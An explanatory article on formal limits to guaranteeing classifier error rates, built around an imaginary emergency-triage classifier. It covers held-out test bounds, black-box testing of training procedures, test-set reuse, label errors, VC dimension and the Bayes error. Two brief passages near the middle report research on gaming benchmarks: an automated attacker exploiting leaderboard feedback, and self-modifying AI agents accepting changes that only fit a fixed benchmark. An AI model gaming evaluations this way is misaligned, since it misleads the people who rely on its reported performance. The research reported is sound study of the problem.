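# Formal limits on guaranteeing the error rates of learned classifiers

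## What does it mean to guarantee a classifier's error rate?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. A training program produces a learned classifier by fitting it to examples with known answers. Anyone who relies on the classifier wants to know its error rate, which is how often it will be wrong on new cases. Statistical learning theory is the study of what people can prove about that rate, and from which assumptions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed it in the 1970s, and Leslie Valiant gave it a form suited to computer science in 1984. Some useful guarantees need little more than a fair sample of labelled cases. Others are impossible, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of results in logic and computing that go back to Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

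### A classifier for emergency patients

The example from here on is an imaginary hospital emergency department, where a nurse records each arriving patient's age, vital signs and main complaint. A classifier uses this record to label the patient urgent or non-urgent. Five percent of patients are truly urgent. Doctors later decide from each patient's chart whether the patient was truly urgent, and their verdict counts as the true label in the mathematics.

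The population is the probability distribution from which these cases come, each case being a record *x* together with its true label *y*. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, write *P* for this distribution and define the error rate of a classifier *h* as

$$\mathrm{er}_P(h) = P\{(x,y) : h(x) \neq y\},$$

which is the probability that *h* gives the next case from *P* the wrong label. Nobody at the hospital knows *P*. What the hospital has is a finite pile of past cases, which it splits in two. The training data go into fitting the classifier, and the test data stay out of the fitting so that they can serve as a check.

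Most guarantees assume that the cases are independent draws from *P*, so every patient comes from the same distribution and one patient's case carries no information about another's. This assumption may not hold for real arrivals. A coach crash can bring in twenty similar injuries within an hour, and a person with heart failure may come in four times in one winter. Some guarantees need only exchangeability, the weaker condition that the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

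A training program searches a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it can return. A very small class for the hospital would contain only rules of the form "urgent if the heart rate is at least *t*", one for each threshold *t*. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights gives a far richer class. The richness of a class, which the VC dimension measures, affects how much the training data alone can show about the returned classifier.

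With so few urgent patients, the error rate is a poor summary by itself. A rule that labels everybody non-urgent has an error rate of 5% and misses every emergency. Medicine therefore uses several separate rates. Suppose that 10,000 patients pass through the department, with these results:

| | Truly urgent | Truly non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled urgent | 450 | 1,900 | 2,350 |
| Labelled non-urgent | 50 | 7,600 | 7,650 |
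| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the system labels urgent, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it labels non-urgent, here 7,600 of 9,500, or 80%. The positive predictive value is the share of patients labelled urgent who really are urgent, here 450 of 2,350, or about 19%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients labelled non-urgent who really are non-urgent, here 7,600 of 7,650, or 99.3%. The overall error rate is 19.5%, nearly four times that of the rule that labels everybody non-urgent, though few doctors would prefer that rule.

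A system may also abstain, leaving a case unlabelled and passing it to a person. Abstention makes it easier to keep errors low on the remaining cases, but it gives staff more work. Anyone who quotes those lower error rates also has to report how many cases the system passed on, because a system that abstains on every case makes no errors.

### What "misses fewer than 1% of emergencies" can mean

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital that "this system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies". Taken literally, this means that the system's sensitivity is above 99%. The classifier in the table falls well short of that, because it misses 10% of emergencies. But the missed patients are only 0.5% of all arrivals and about 0.65% of those it labels non-urgent, and a careless writer could describe either figure in almost the same words. Even the literal claim means little unless the vendor also reports specificity,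 because a system can miss no emergencies by labeling everyone urgent.

The vendor may also be reporting only a measurement. Four misses among 500 emergencies in a test is an observed rate of 0.8%, and another 500 emergencies would have given a somewhat different figure. A guarantee is a bound on the true rate with a confidence level, which is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the bound holds. At 95% confidence, a vendor who repeated the whole process many times with new patients would state a false bound at most about 5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliably the method produces true bounds, not the chance that a particular patient gets the right label.

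Then there is the word "system". It could refer to the fitted classifier that the hospital is about to switch on, or to the training procedure that produced it. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, keep the two apart by defining two error rates. Write $\hat f_n$ for the classifier that a procedure $\mathcal{A}$ returns after training on *n* cases. Its own error rate is $R_P(\hat f_n)$, which varies with the training cases that chance supplied. The error rate of the procedure is the average of this quantity over all the training sets that chance might have supplied:

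$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_P(\hat f_n)\big].$$

A hospital buying one finished classifier needs that classifier's error rate, while a hospital chain that will retrain the system on each hospital's own patients has more use for the average error rate across the retrained classifiers.

Held-out test data can certify only the finished classifier, not the procedure that trained it. For the procedure, Luo and Barber proved a severe limit on any test that can run the training program any number of times but cannot inspect its code, and that must be valid for every training program and every population. They also assume infinitely many possible cases, since with finitely many an exhaustive search would be enough. For a 1% error threshold and 95% confidence, their bound implies that reliably certifying even a procedure that never errs takes about 300 times as many cases as one training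 run uses. If the procedure trains on 5,000 patients, the hospital needs about 1.5 million. To certify a single fitted classifier at the same level, about 300 held-out patients are enough if it makes no errors on them.

The gap is so wide because each training run gives, in effect, one independent trial of the procedure. The simplest test splits the data into batches, trains on all but one case in each batch and checks the result on the case left out. Luo and Barber show that no black-box test can do much better, although this one looks wasteful. It also doesn't help to assume that the procedure is stable, meaning that dropping one training case changes the losses only a little, unless the assumption is so strong that every training run gives nearly the same error rate.

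Many developers use cross-validation, which trains on all but one portion of the data, tests on that portion, repeats this for every portion, and averages the errors. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least squares regression with Gaussian noise, this average estimates the mean error over training sets better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. The proof does not cover classifiers, though earlier authors had also noticed that the cross-validation figure is only weakly related to the model's own error. A confidence level reported with an error rate also needs proof. In a simulation of a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that the usual 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, rather than the nominal 10%. The usual formula ignores the correlation between the measured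 errors, which arises because each case is used in both training and testing.

"Fewer than 1%" is also an average over patients. If the four missed emergencies in the vendor's test were the only four among people under 25, the system missed every emergency in that group and still met the claim. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's fall in blood pressure. Her ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. A patient would reasonably want the 95% to hold for people with the same record. When records vary continuously, no method of predicting ranges can guarantee this for every population unless its ranges are too wide to be useful.

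The vendor's figure came from one hospital, and the buyer may be another. An oxygen reading that signals danger at sea level can be ordinary in a mountain town, so the same record may need a different label. Suppose the vendor has labelled cases from the first hospital and many unlabelled records from the second. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, if nothing is known about the classifier, these data determine its accuracy at the second hospital only when assumptions about how the populations differ are enough to determine how records and labels are related there. Without such assumptions, someone has to label cases at the second hospital.

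Finally, a theorem may bound the gap between a classifier's error rate and the best achievable rate without bounding the error rate itself. Suppose that 10% of patients whose record reads "aged 60, mild chest pain, normal vital signs" are urgent. Any rule that sees only the record will be wrong for at least 10% of this group. The average of such unavoidable errors over all records is the Bayes error, and only better inputs, such as a blood test, can lower it. The hypothesis class sets a further lower limit. If the best heart-rate threshold has an error rate of 4%, a guarantee of coming within one percentage point of it permits 5%, the same rate the hospital would get by labelling every patient non-urgent. Bousquet and colleagues study the realizable case, where the class contains rules with error rates arbitrarily close to zero, so the two kinds of guarantee coincide. The hospital's problem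 is not realizable, because emergency patients with identical records often turn out differently.

### Four kinds of limit

A guarantee can fail to exist because of the data, what programs can decide, what a set of axioms can prove, or how much computation is needed. These obstacles call for different remedies, and a theorem about one rarely settles anything about the others.

A limit is statistical when two populations could have produced the same data but the guarantee would hold in only one of them. Faster computers do not remove such a limit. Suppose the hospital's classifier labels 100 test patients without an error. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would do the same about 37 times in 100, so the test is too small to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Testing more patients would solve this problem, but more patients from the first hospital would not help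 a buyer at the second.

In computability theory, a yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers every instance correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing's 1936 work led to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

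Both theorems rule out less than people often assume. They show that no single method can settle the question for every program, but mathematicians may still be able to settle it for one particular program or a restricted family. Rice's theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a given line, or to checking tools that may answer "don't know".

A class of classifiers is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some learner can, with high probability, find a classifier whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class, using a number of examples that does not depend on the population. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) uses the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every computable class, whether it is PAC learnable.

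A statement is provable only relative to a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. The system is consistent if no statement can be both proved and refuted in it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system able to carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has some statement in its language that can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms. Logicians call such a statement independent of the axioms. His second theorem, which requires the system to carry out slightly more arithmetic, is that no such system contains a proof of its own consistency.

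Raatikainen (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, warns against taking the first theorem to mean that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. A statement is unprovable only relative to a system, and anyone can move to a stronger system, for example by adding that statement as an axiom. The theorem's premise about arithmetic also matters, since Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete and that a program can decide every statement in it.

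Caro took a formal system and constructed a class of classifiers that is PAC learnable if and only if the system is consistent. If the system is consistent and Gödel's second theorem applies to it, the class is learnable, but this cannot be proved within the system.

The remaining limits concern complexity. A program can decide the question, but the computation may take too long. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its neural network would label any possible record with a systolic blood pressure below 80 "non-urgent". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that questions of this form are NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. However, NP-hardness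 concerns the worst instances, and a program may still be able to check the network that a particular hospital uses in a reasonable time.

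## What does a held-out test set guarantee?

Held-out test cases let the hospital bound the error rate of one finished classifier, whatever the population is, without knowing how the classifier works. The bound requires only that the test cases are independent draws from the population and that the classifier was finished before anyone looked at them.

### Counting errors on fresh cases

Suppose the classifier's true error rate is *p* and the hospital runs it on *n* fresh cases. Each case has the same probability *p* of getting a wrong label, independently of the others. The number of errors *K* therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at most *k* errors is

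$$\Pr_p(K \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The hospital sees *k* errors and wants an upper limit on *p*. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the largest *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

$$\bar p(k) = \max\{\,p : \Pr_p(K \le k) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The true rate exceeds this bound only when the error count is so low that a count of that size or smaller had a probability below δ. All such counts together have a probability below δ, so the bound holds with a confidence level of at least 1 − δ. The argument doesn't depend on the distribution or the classifier, and *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) states the theorem for any choice of both. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the bound is often a little wider than necessary.

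Hoeffding's inequality is a cruder alternative with a simpler formula. The chance that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by *t* or more is at most

$$e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The vendor reported four misses among 500 emergencies, a rate of 0.8%. At 95% confidence, the exact upper bound on the true miss rate is about 1.8%, which is too high to support the vendor's claim of "fewer than 1%". Hoeffding's bound is about 6.3%. It is looser because it ignores the fact that error counts vary much less from sample to sample when the true rate is near zero than when it is near one half. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also found the exact interval much tighter for rates near 0 and 1.

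To support that claim, the hospital must test the system on urgent patients, because sensitivity is measured only on them. If the system's true miss rate were 1%, the probability of no misses among *n* urgent patients would be 0.99 to the power *n*. This is just over 0.05 for 298 patients and just under it for 299. So 299 urgent patients without a miss show a sensitivity of at least 99% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 for the same guarantee.

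Because only 5% of arrivals are urgent, the hospital has to wait for about 6,000 arrivals to collect 299 urgent ones. Doctors have to review every patient's chart, because if they reviewed only the patients whom the classifier labelled urgent, they would never find an urgent patient it had missed. The 6,000 arrivals also include about 5,700 non-urgent patients, enough to place specificity above 79% if the observed figure is 80%.

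The number grows if the hospital is willing to accept some misses:

| Misses allowed | Urgent patients needed | Arrivals at 5% prevalence | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 12,560 | 39% |
| 4 | 913 | 18,260 | 52% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 33,860 | 77% |

The last column shows a reason not to choose the smallest test. A system that misses 0.5% of emergencies is well within the standard, but it would fail the 299-patient test more than three times out of four. A larger test that permits a few misses gives a good system a better chance of passing.

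The hospital also has to choose its row before the test begins. Suppose it starts with 299 patients, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473 in the hope of seeing no more misses. A system that truly misses 1% of emergencies then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Testing the training procedure

All this concerns one fitted classifier. To claim that its training program produces good classifiers, the vendor needs far more data, as Luo and Barber's theorem showed for a 1% threshold. The theorem's premises determine whom it affects.

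In Luo and Barber's definition of a black-box test, the tester starts with *N* labelled cases. In each round, the tester builds a dataset, which may be a subsample of the real cases or include invented ones, runs the training program on it, and examines the resulting classifier in any way. Each round can build on the results of earlier rounds. After finitely many rounds, the tester either certifies the program or does not, without reading its code. Luo and Barber adapted this definition from Kim and Barber's *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2022).

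Validity for every program and every population means that, whenever a program's average error rate over training sets of size *n* is at or above a threshold τ, the chance of certifying it is at most α. For a program $\mathcal{A}$ that really is below the threshold, the theorem then limits the chance of certification to

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tilde\tau-R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})}{R_P^{\max}-\tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

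or to 1, if the expression is larger. Here $R_P^{\max}$ is the error rate of the worst possible classifier on the population, and $\tilde\tau = \tau\left(1+\frac{\alpha^{-1}-1}{N}\right)$ is almost equal to τ when *N* is large.

Suppose the threshold and α are both 5%, the worst possible classifier errs on every case, and the program is perfect, with an average error rate of 0. With ten times as much data as one training run uses, the chance of certifying this program is at most 0.05 × (1/0.95)¹⁰, or about 8%. The bound reaches 100% only with between 58 and 59 times as much data as one training run uses.

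The 8% comes from considering an imaginary faulty program that trains perfect classifiers unless its training set contains a certain rare kind of record, in which case it returns a classifier that is wrong about everybody. If 5% of training sets contain such a record, the program's average error rate is 5% and the tester may certify it at most 5% of the time. But ten training sets' worth of data contain no such record about 60% of the time, and the faulty program then behaves exactly like a perfect one. A tester who certified perfect programs more than 5/60 of the time, or about 8%, would therefore certify the faulty one more than 5% of the time. Inventing extra cases does not help, because there are infinitely many possible records and the tester does not know which kind causes the fault.

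The simple test that checks one left-out case per batch nearly reaches this limit. If there are no errors in 59 batches, the tester can certify an average error rate below 5%. With only ten batches, a program with a 5% average error rate would produce no errors about 60% of the time, so the tester can certify only about one in twelve of the programs that make no errors, chosen at random.

Luo and Barber also show roughly how stable a program must be for this limit not to apply. Stability is measured here by the chance that leaving out one training case changes whether the classifier is right about a new patient. For a program that trains on 5,000 patients, the limit applies in full even if the tester may assume that this chance is at most 4 in 10,000. If the chance is below one in a million, the error rates of individual classifiers differ from the program's average by at most one percentage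 point on average, so the hospital can learn most of what it wants to know by testing one classifier. The theorems don't settle what happens between these two levels. Kim and Barber proved a similar limit on using black-box tests to show that a program is stable, so the assumption has to come from an analysis of the program. Such analyses exist for simple methods, including nearest-neighbour rules, which label a patient by the most similar past cases.

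Suppose the vendor retrains its system every month. A test of January's classifier guarantees nothing about February's, and it counts as only one trial of the training program. The hospital can test each new version on fresh patients before switching it on, in addition to following any regulatory rules for updating medical devices. A large department could manage this, but it would take some effort. If all twelve versions in a year missed 1% of emergencies, there would be a nearly one-half chance that at least one passed the 299-patient test. To hold the chance of any false certificate in the year to 5%, the hospital would have to test each version on 546 urgent patients without a miss, which would require about 11,000 arrivals a month.

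A vendor that claims its training method beats a competitor's faces the same difficulty. Luo and Barber prove a corresponding limit for comparisons between two training methods, but comparing two finished classifiers on held-out patients remains easy.

### Using the same test set again

The binomial argument requires the classifier to be independent of the test cases. A developer who tests several versions on them and keeps the best one breaks this condition, even if no test case was used in training.

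When the versions are all fixed in advance, a larger test set is enough to restore the guarantee. The chance that at least one of *m* bad versions passes is at most *m* times the chance that a single one does (the union bound). For 100 versions, the hospital therefore runs each test at 99.95% confidence, which requires 757 urgent patients without a miss instead of 299.

Developers usually look at the score, change something and test again, so each new version depends on the test cases through the earlier scores. In ordinary holdout testing, the margin of error then grows exponentially faster with the number of versions than it would if the versions were fixed in advance, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). To answer *m* such adaptive questions accurately with plain averages over the test set, a developer may need a number of test cases proportional to *m*.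 For questions fixed in advance, a number proportional to the logarithm of *m* is enough.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 attributes, and labeled every record at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their imaginary analyst picked the 500 attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, dropped those whose correlation did not hold up on the test set, and built a classifier that took a vote of the rest. It scored over 63% on the test set but about 50% on fresh records.

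Limiting what developers learn from each test restores the guarantee. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if all the answers so far fit in *b* bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories, and the union bound over those histories applies. Suppose an outside laboratory holds the hospital's test cases and allows a vendor ten attempts. It reports only "pass" or "fail", and the vendor must stop at the first pass. The vendor reaches a fourth attempt only after three failures, so the fourth version depends on nothing else in the test data. The ten versions can therefore be treated as fixed in advance, and 528 urgent patients without a miss are enough for the guarantee. If the laboratory published full scores, this calculation would no longer hold.

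Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure called Thresholdout for developers who need more than a verdict. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two nearly agree, the developer receives only the training score. Otherwise, the developer receives the test score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as long as the training score is rarely misleading. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

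In practice, reusing a test set has done less damage than the theory allows. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on a public part of the test set, then ranks them at the end by their scores on a hidden part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Among the best entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included one competition with a public test set of 90 cases and another with about 4,000 cases from seven people. A hospital could have the same problem if its test set contains many visits by the same few patients.

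In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose hyperparameters, the settings that control training, either on separate validation data, as the usual rule requires, or on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark. On three of the five benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, and the inflation was smaller than the variation between repeated runs for 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and model design. They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly.

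That conclusion is reasonable for researchers comparing two models, but not for a hospital that needs an absolute error rate. Tuning on the test set always pushes the score up, whereas random variation can move it either way, and an inflation of one percentage point would use up an entire 1% allowance for missed emergencies.

The proposed explanations for the mild results also apply only partly to triage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models built for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand chances to fit the noise. This may well be true of triage models too. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, but a triage system with two labels gets little of this protection.

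Another explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear new records and ignore other scores, so they learn little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when submissions are judged on several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically with the number of submissions, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions. When the leaderboard showed the score profile of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49%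 when it showed only new records on the overall score. Ordinary developers do not behave like this attacker, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises without one. A triage vendor does, however, weigh several criteria against one another, including sensitivity, specificity and the number of abstentions.

Automated development could also increase the reuse of test sets. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score best on a fixed benchmark. With 2,000 test cases, one common selection method accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly a fifth of those it accepted. With 10,000 test cases, it still accepted 71 such changes.

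### Wrong reference labels

A test counts how often the classifier disagrees with the recorded labels. The calculations so far assume that the doctors' labels are correct, but doctors who review a chart can be wrong about whether the patient was in danger. In that case the binomial bound still holds for the rate of disagreement, but testing more patients does not bring that rate closer to the true error rate.

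*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Suppose that exactly 3.3% of the hospital's labels are wrong and that a classifier disagrees with only 1% of all the labels. The classifier must repeat most of the wrong labels, so its true error rate is between 2.3% and 4.3%.

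Label errors distort measured sensitivity much more when the condition is rare. In the example of 10,000 arrivals with 500 real emergencies, reviewers who wrongly recorded 1% of the non-urgent patients as urgent would add 95 false emergencies. A perfect classifier would label all 95 non-urgent, but these would count as misses and lower its measured sensitivity to 84%. If half of all arrivals were urgent, the same 1% error rate would lower it only to 99%.

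The opposite mistake is worse because it hides the classifier's misses. Suppose reviewers overlook 25 of the 500 emergencies, perhaps because the symptoms were vague, and the classifier labels the same 25 patients non-urgent but catches the rest. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 95%. A classifier is likely to repeat the reviewers' errors when the same reviewers label both the training and test data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models trained on chest X-ray datasets may learn the annotators' errors instead of the signs of disease.

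Better labels can change a result a great deal, but the size of the change is easy to overstate. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who read 50 medical images without AI help scored 60.4% against the original labels and 78.4% against the judgement of independent radiologists. But the second figure covers only the 27 unambiguous images, and 21 of those belonged to one class, so a reader who assigned that class to every image would have scored 77.8%.

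A hospital can have a second panel re-examine a random sample of its labels and apply the same binomial bound to the panel's corrections. But to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,000 of the patients recorded as non-urgent were really urgent, the panel would have to review about 6,000 of their charts and find no urgent cases.

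## Can training data alone guarantee a low error rate?

Training data can support a guarantee about a classifier if the learning program chooses from a limited class of rules, though the guarantee may only be that the chosen rule is nearly as good as the best in the class. No guarantee holds for every population when the program may return any rule. A vendor may prefer to argue from the training data because testing on held-out patients is expensive, but having learned from 5,000 cases is not enough by itself to show that a classifier is good.

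### Why every learner fails on some population

Suppose that only 2*m* different records are possible, all equally common, and that the vendor trains the program on *m* cases. The training data include at most half of the possible records. Suppose also that a fair coin toss determined each record's true label. The training labels carry no information about the labels of the other records, so any prediction for one of those records is wrong with probability 1/2. At least half of new patients have records outside the training data. The program's error rate, averaged over all possible coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

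If the program's expected error rate, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling gives it an expected error rate of 1/4 or more. Each record in that population has one fixed label, so some rule makes no errors, but the program has too little data to find it.

Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, uses the fact that the expected error rate is at least 1/4 to show how likely a high error rate is. If the error rate exceeded 1/8 with probability below 1/7, the expected error rate would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. So the error rate must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

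The argument works whenever the class of rules shatters some set of 2*m* records, meaning that for each way of labelling the records, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The rules "urgent if the heart rate is at least *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels a patient at 80 beats per minute as urgent and one at 120 as non-urgent. Linear rules compare a weighted sum of measurements with a cutoff, and their VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements.

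For a class with VC dimension *d* and at most *d*/2 training cases, the theorem is

$$\inf_{\mathcal A}\ \sup_{P}\ \Pr\big(\mathrm{er}_P(\hat f_m) > \tfrac18\big) \ \ge\ \tfrac17,$$

where *P* ranges over the populations that some rule in the class labels perfectly. The order of choices matters. The vendor picks a program $\mathcal A$ and a number of cases *m*, and only then does the theorem supply a population that defeats them. Another program might do well on that population, and so might the same program with more data. But if the VC dimension is infinite, there is a hard population for every sample size. No number of cases is then enough for all populations, and the class is not PAC learnable.

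### Averaging over all possible problems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 has almost the same proof but a different conclusion. On records that did not appear in training, every learning program is wrong half the time on average, when all possible labellings of those records are weighted equally. By this measure, a program that always predicts the opposite of what the training data suggest does no worse than any other.

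The VC form rules out a guarantee that covers every population. A single hard population is enough to do this, however unlikely it is. Wolpert's conclusion that all programs perform alike does depend on weighting all possibilities equally.

Those weights describe emergency patients poorly. Under them, a patient with a heart rate of 151 is as likely as not to be labelled differently from an otherwise identical patient at 150. When there are many possible records, nearly all labellings mark about half of them urgent, but the hospital finds that 5% of patients are urgent. A trained classifier would also get 80 or more of 100 unseen records right less than once in a billion tests, so a single result that good is strong evidence against the premise.

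Sutherland likewise objects that the world is not uniformly random, but adds that this leaves open which rules to prefer. She connects the question to David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify any inference from past cases to future ones. The VC dimension cannot settle which rules to prefer. Reversing every answer the heart-rate thresholds give for patients born on an odd date produces a new class with the same VC dimension, and only medical knowledge gives a reason to prefer the original.

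### What a finite VC dimension guarantees

A class of two-label classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This is the main part of what some textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The theorem also shows that any program that returns the rule with the fewest training errors will learn such a class. This works because, with enough cases, no rule in the class has a true error rate much above its training error rate, a property called uniform convergence. However, no program can decide for every class whether its VC dimension is finite.

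The upper bound on the number of cases applies to every population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule with the fewest training errors has an error rate above the best in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\left(\sqrt{d\,(\ln m + 1 - \ln d)}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

In the other direction, for every program there is a population on which, with probability at least 1/64, the excess is at least

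$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{320\,m}}.$$

If some rule in the class is perfect, the excess falls faster, roughly in proportion to *d*/*m*. The lower bound becomes (*d* − 1)/(32*m*), which holds with a probability above 1/100. Sutherland proves this bound using a population in which one record is very common and *d* − 1 rare records share the small remainder. The training data often miss more than half of the rare records, and the no-free-lunch argument applies to them.

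The upper and lower bounds depend on *d* and *m* in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor, but their constants are far apart. For example, suppose a linear rule uses 20 measurements, so that *d* is 21, and its error rate must be within one percentage point of the best with 99% confidence. About 7.5 million patients are enough according to the upper bound, while the lower bound establishes only that 650 are too few. For neural networks with millions of weights, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful.

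Training data can give a much stronger guarantee when the class of rules is small. If the hospital considers only whole-number heart-rate thresholds from 40 to 220, it has 181 rules to choose from. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that, with about 41,000 training patients and 95% confidence, no threshold's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than one percentage point. If the chosen threshold is wrong for 4% of the training patients, its true error rate is at most 5%. This guarantee uses only training data and bounds the error rate itself, not just the excess. The same inequality requires about 15,000 held-out patients to give that margin for one finished classifier.

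However, the hospital learns the 4% figure only after training. Before training, the theorem guarantees only that the learned rule's error rate will be at most slightly above that of the best rule in the class, which may still be high. A richer class may contain a better rule, but finding it takes more data.

PAC learnability in this sense also ignores computing time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys results showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can learn certain classes of functions. These results, like the no-free-lunch theorems, are easy to overstate. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues used a related theorem to argue that human-like AI is computationally infeasible. Sutherland replies that the theorem shows that for every fast learner there is some population it cannot learn, but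 does not establish whether human behaviour is such a population.

### Patients with the same record and different diagnoses

In the hard populations of the no-free-lunch proof, a perfect rule exists. In an emergency department it does not, because patients with the same record can have different illnesses. Suppose for simplicity that the hospital's 10,000 patients have only four different records:

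| Record | Patients | Truly urgent | Label with fewest errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, low blood pressure | 300 | 240 | Urgent | 60 |
| Chest pain, normal vital signs | 1,000 | 100 | Non-urgent | 100 |
| Fever, fast heart rate | 700 | 140 | Non-urgent | 140 |
| Minor injury, normal vital signs | 8,000 | 20 | Non-urgent | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 320 |

A classifier has to give all patients with the same record the same label, so the best it can do is to choose the commoner one. If these counts reflect the population exactly, the Bayes error is 3.2%. In general, if η(*x*) is the probability that a patient with record *x* is urgent, the Bayes error is

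$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}\big].$$

The rule with the 3.2% error rate would be a bad triage rule, because it misses 260 of the 500 emergencies. If the hospital labels the first three groups urgent, it catches 480 of them, a sensitivity of 96%, but it also gets 1,520 false alarms and the error rate rises to 15.4%. The hospital can therefore miss fewer emergencies even though the diagnoses overlap, but only by accepting more false alarms.

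Better inputs make that choice easier. Suppose a blood test is positive in 120 of the 1,000 patients with chest pain and normal vital signs, including 95 of the 100 urgent ones. The best rule now makes 30 errors in this group instead of 100, and the Bayes error falls to 2.5%. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* that bigger models and more data of the same kind can bring predictions up to the limit, while new kinds of measurement can move it. Those measurements can be expensive. The paper cites a meteorological finding that extending forecasts by three to five days would require atmospheric sensors with ten times the resolution.

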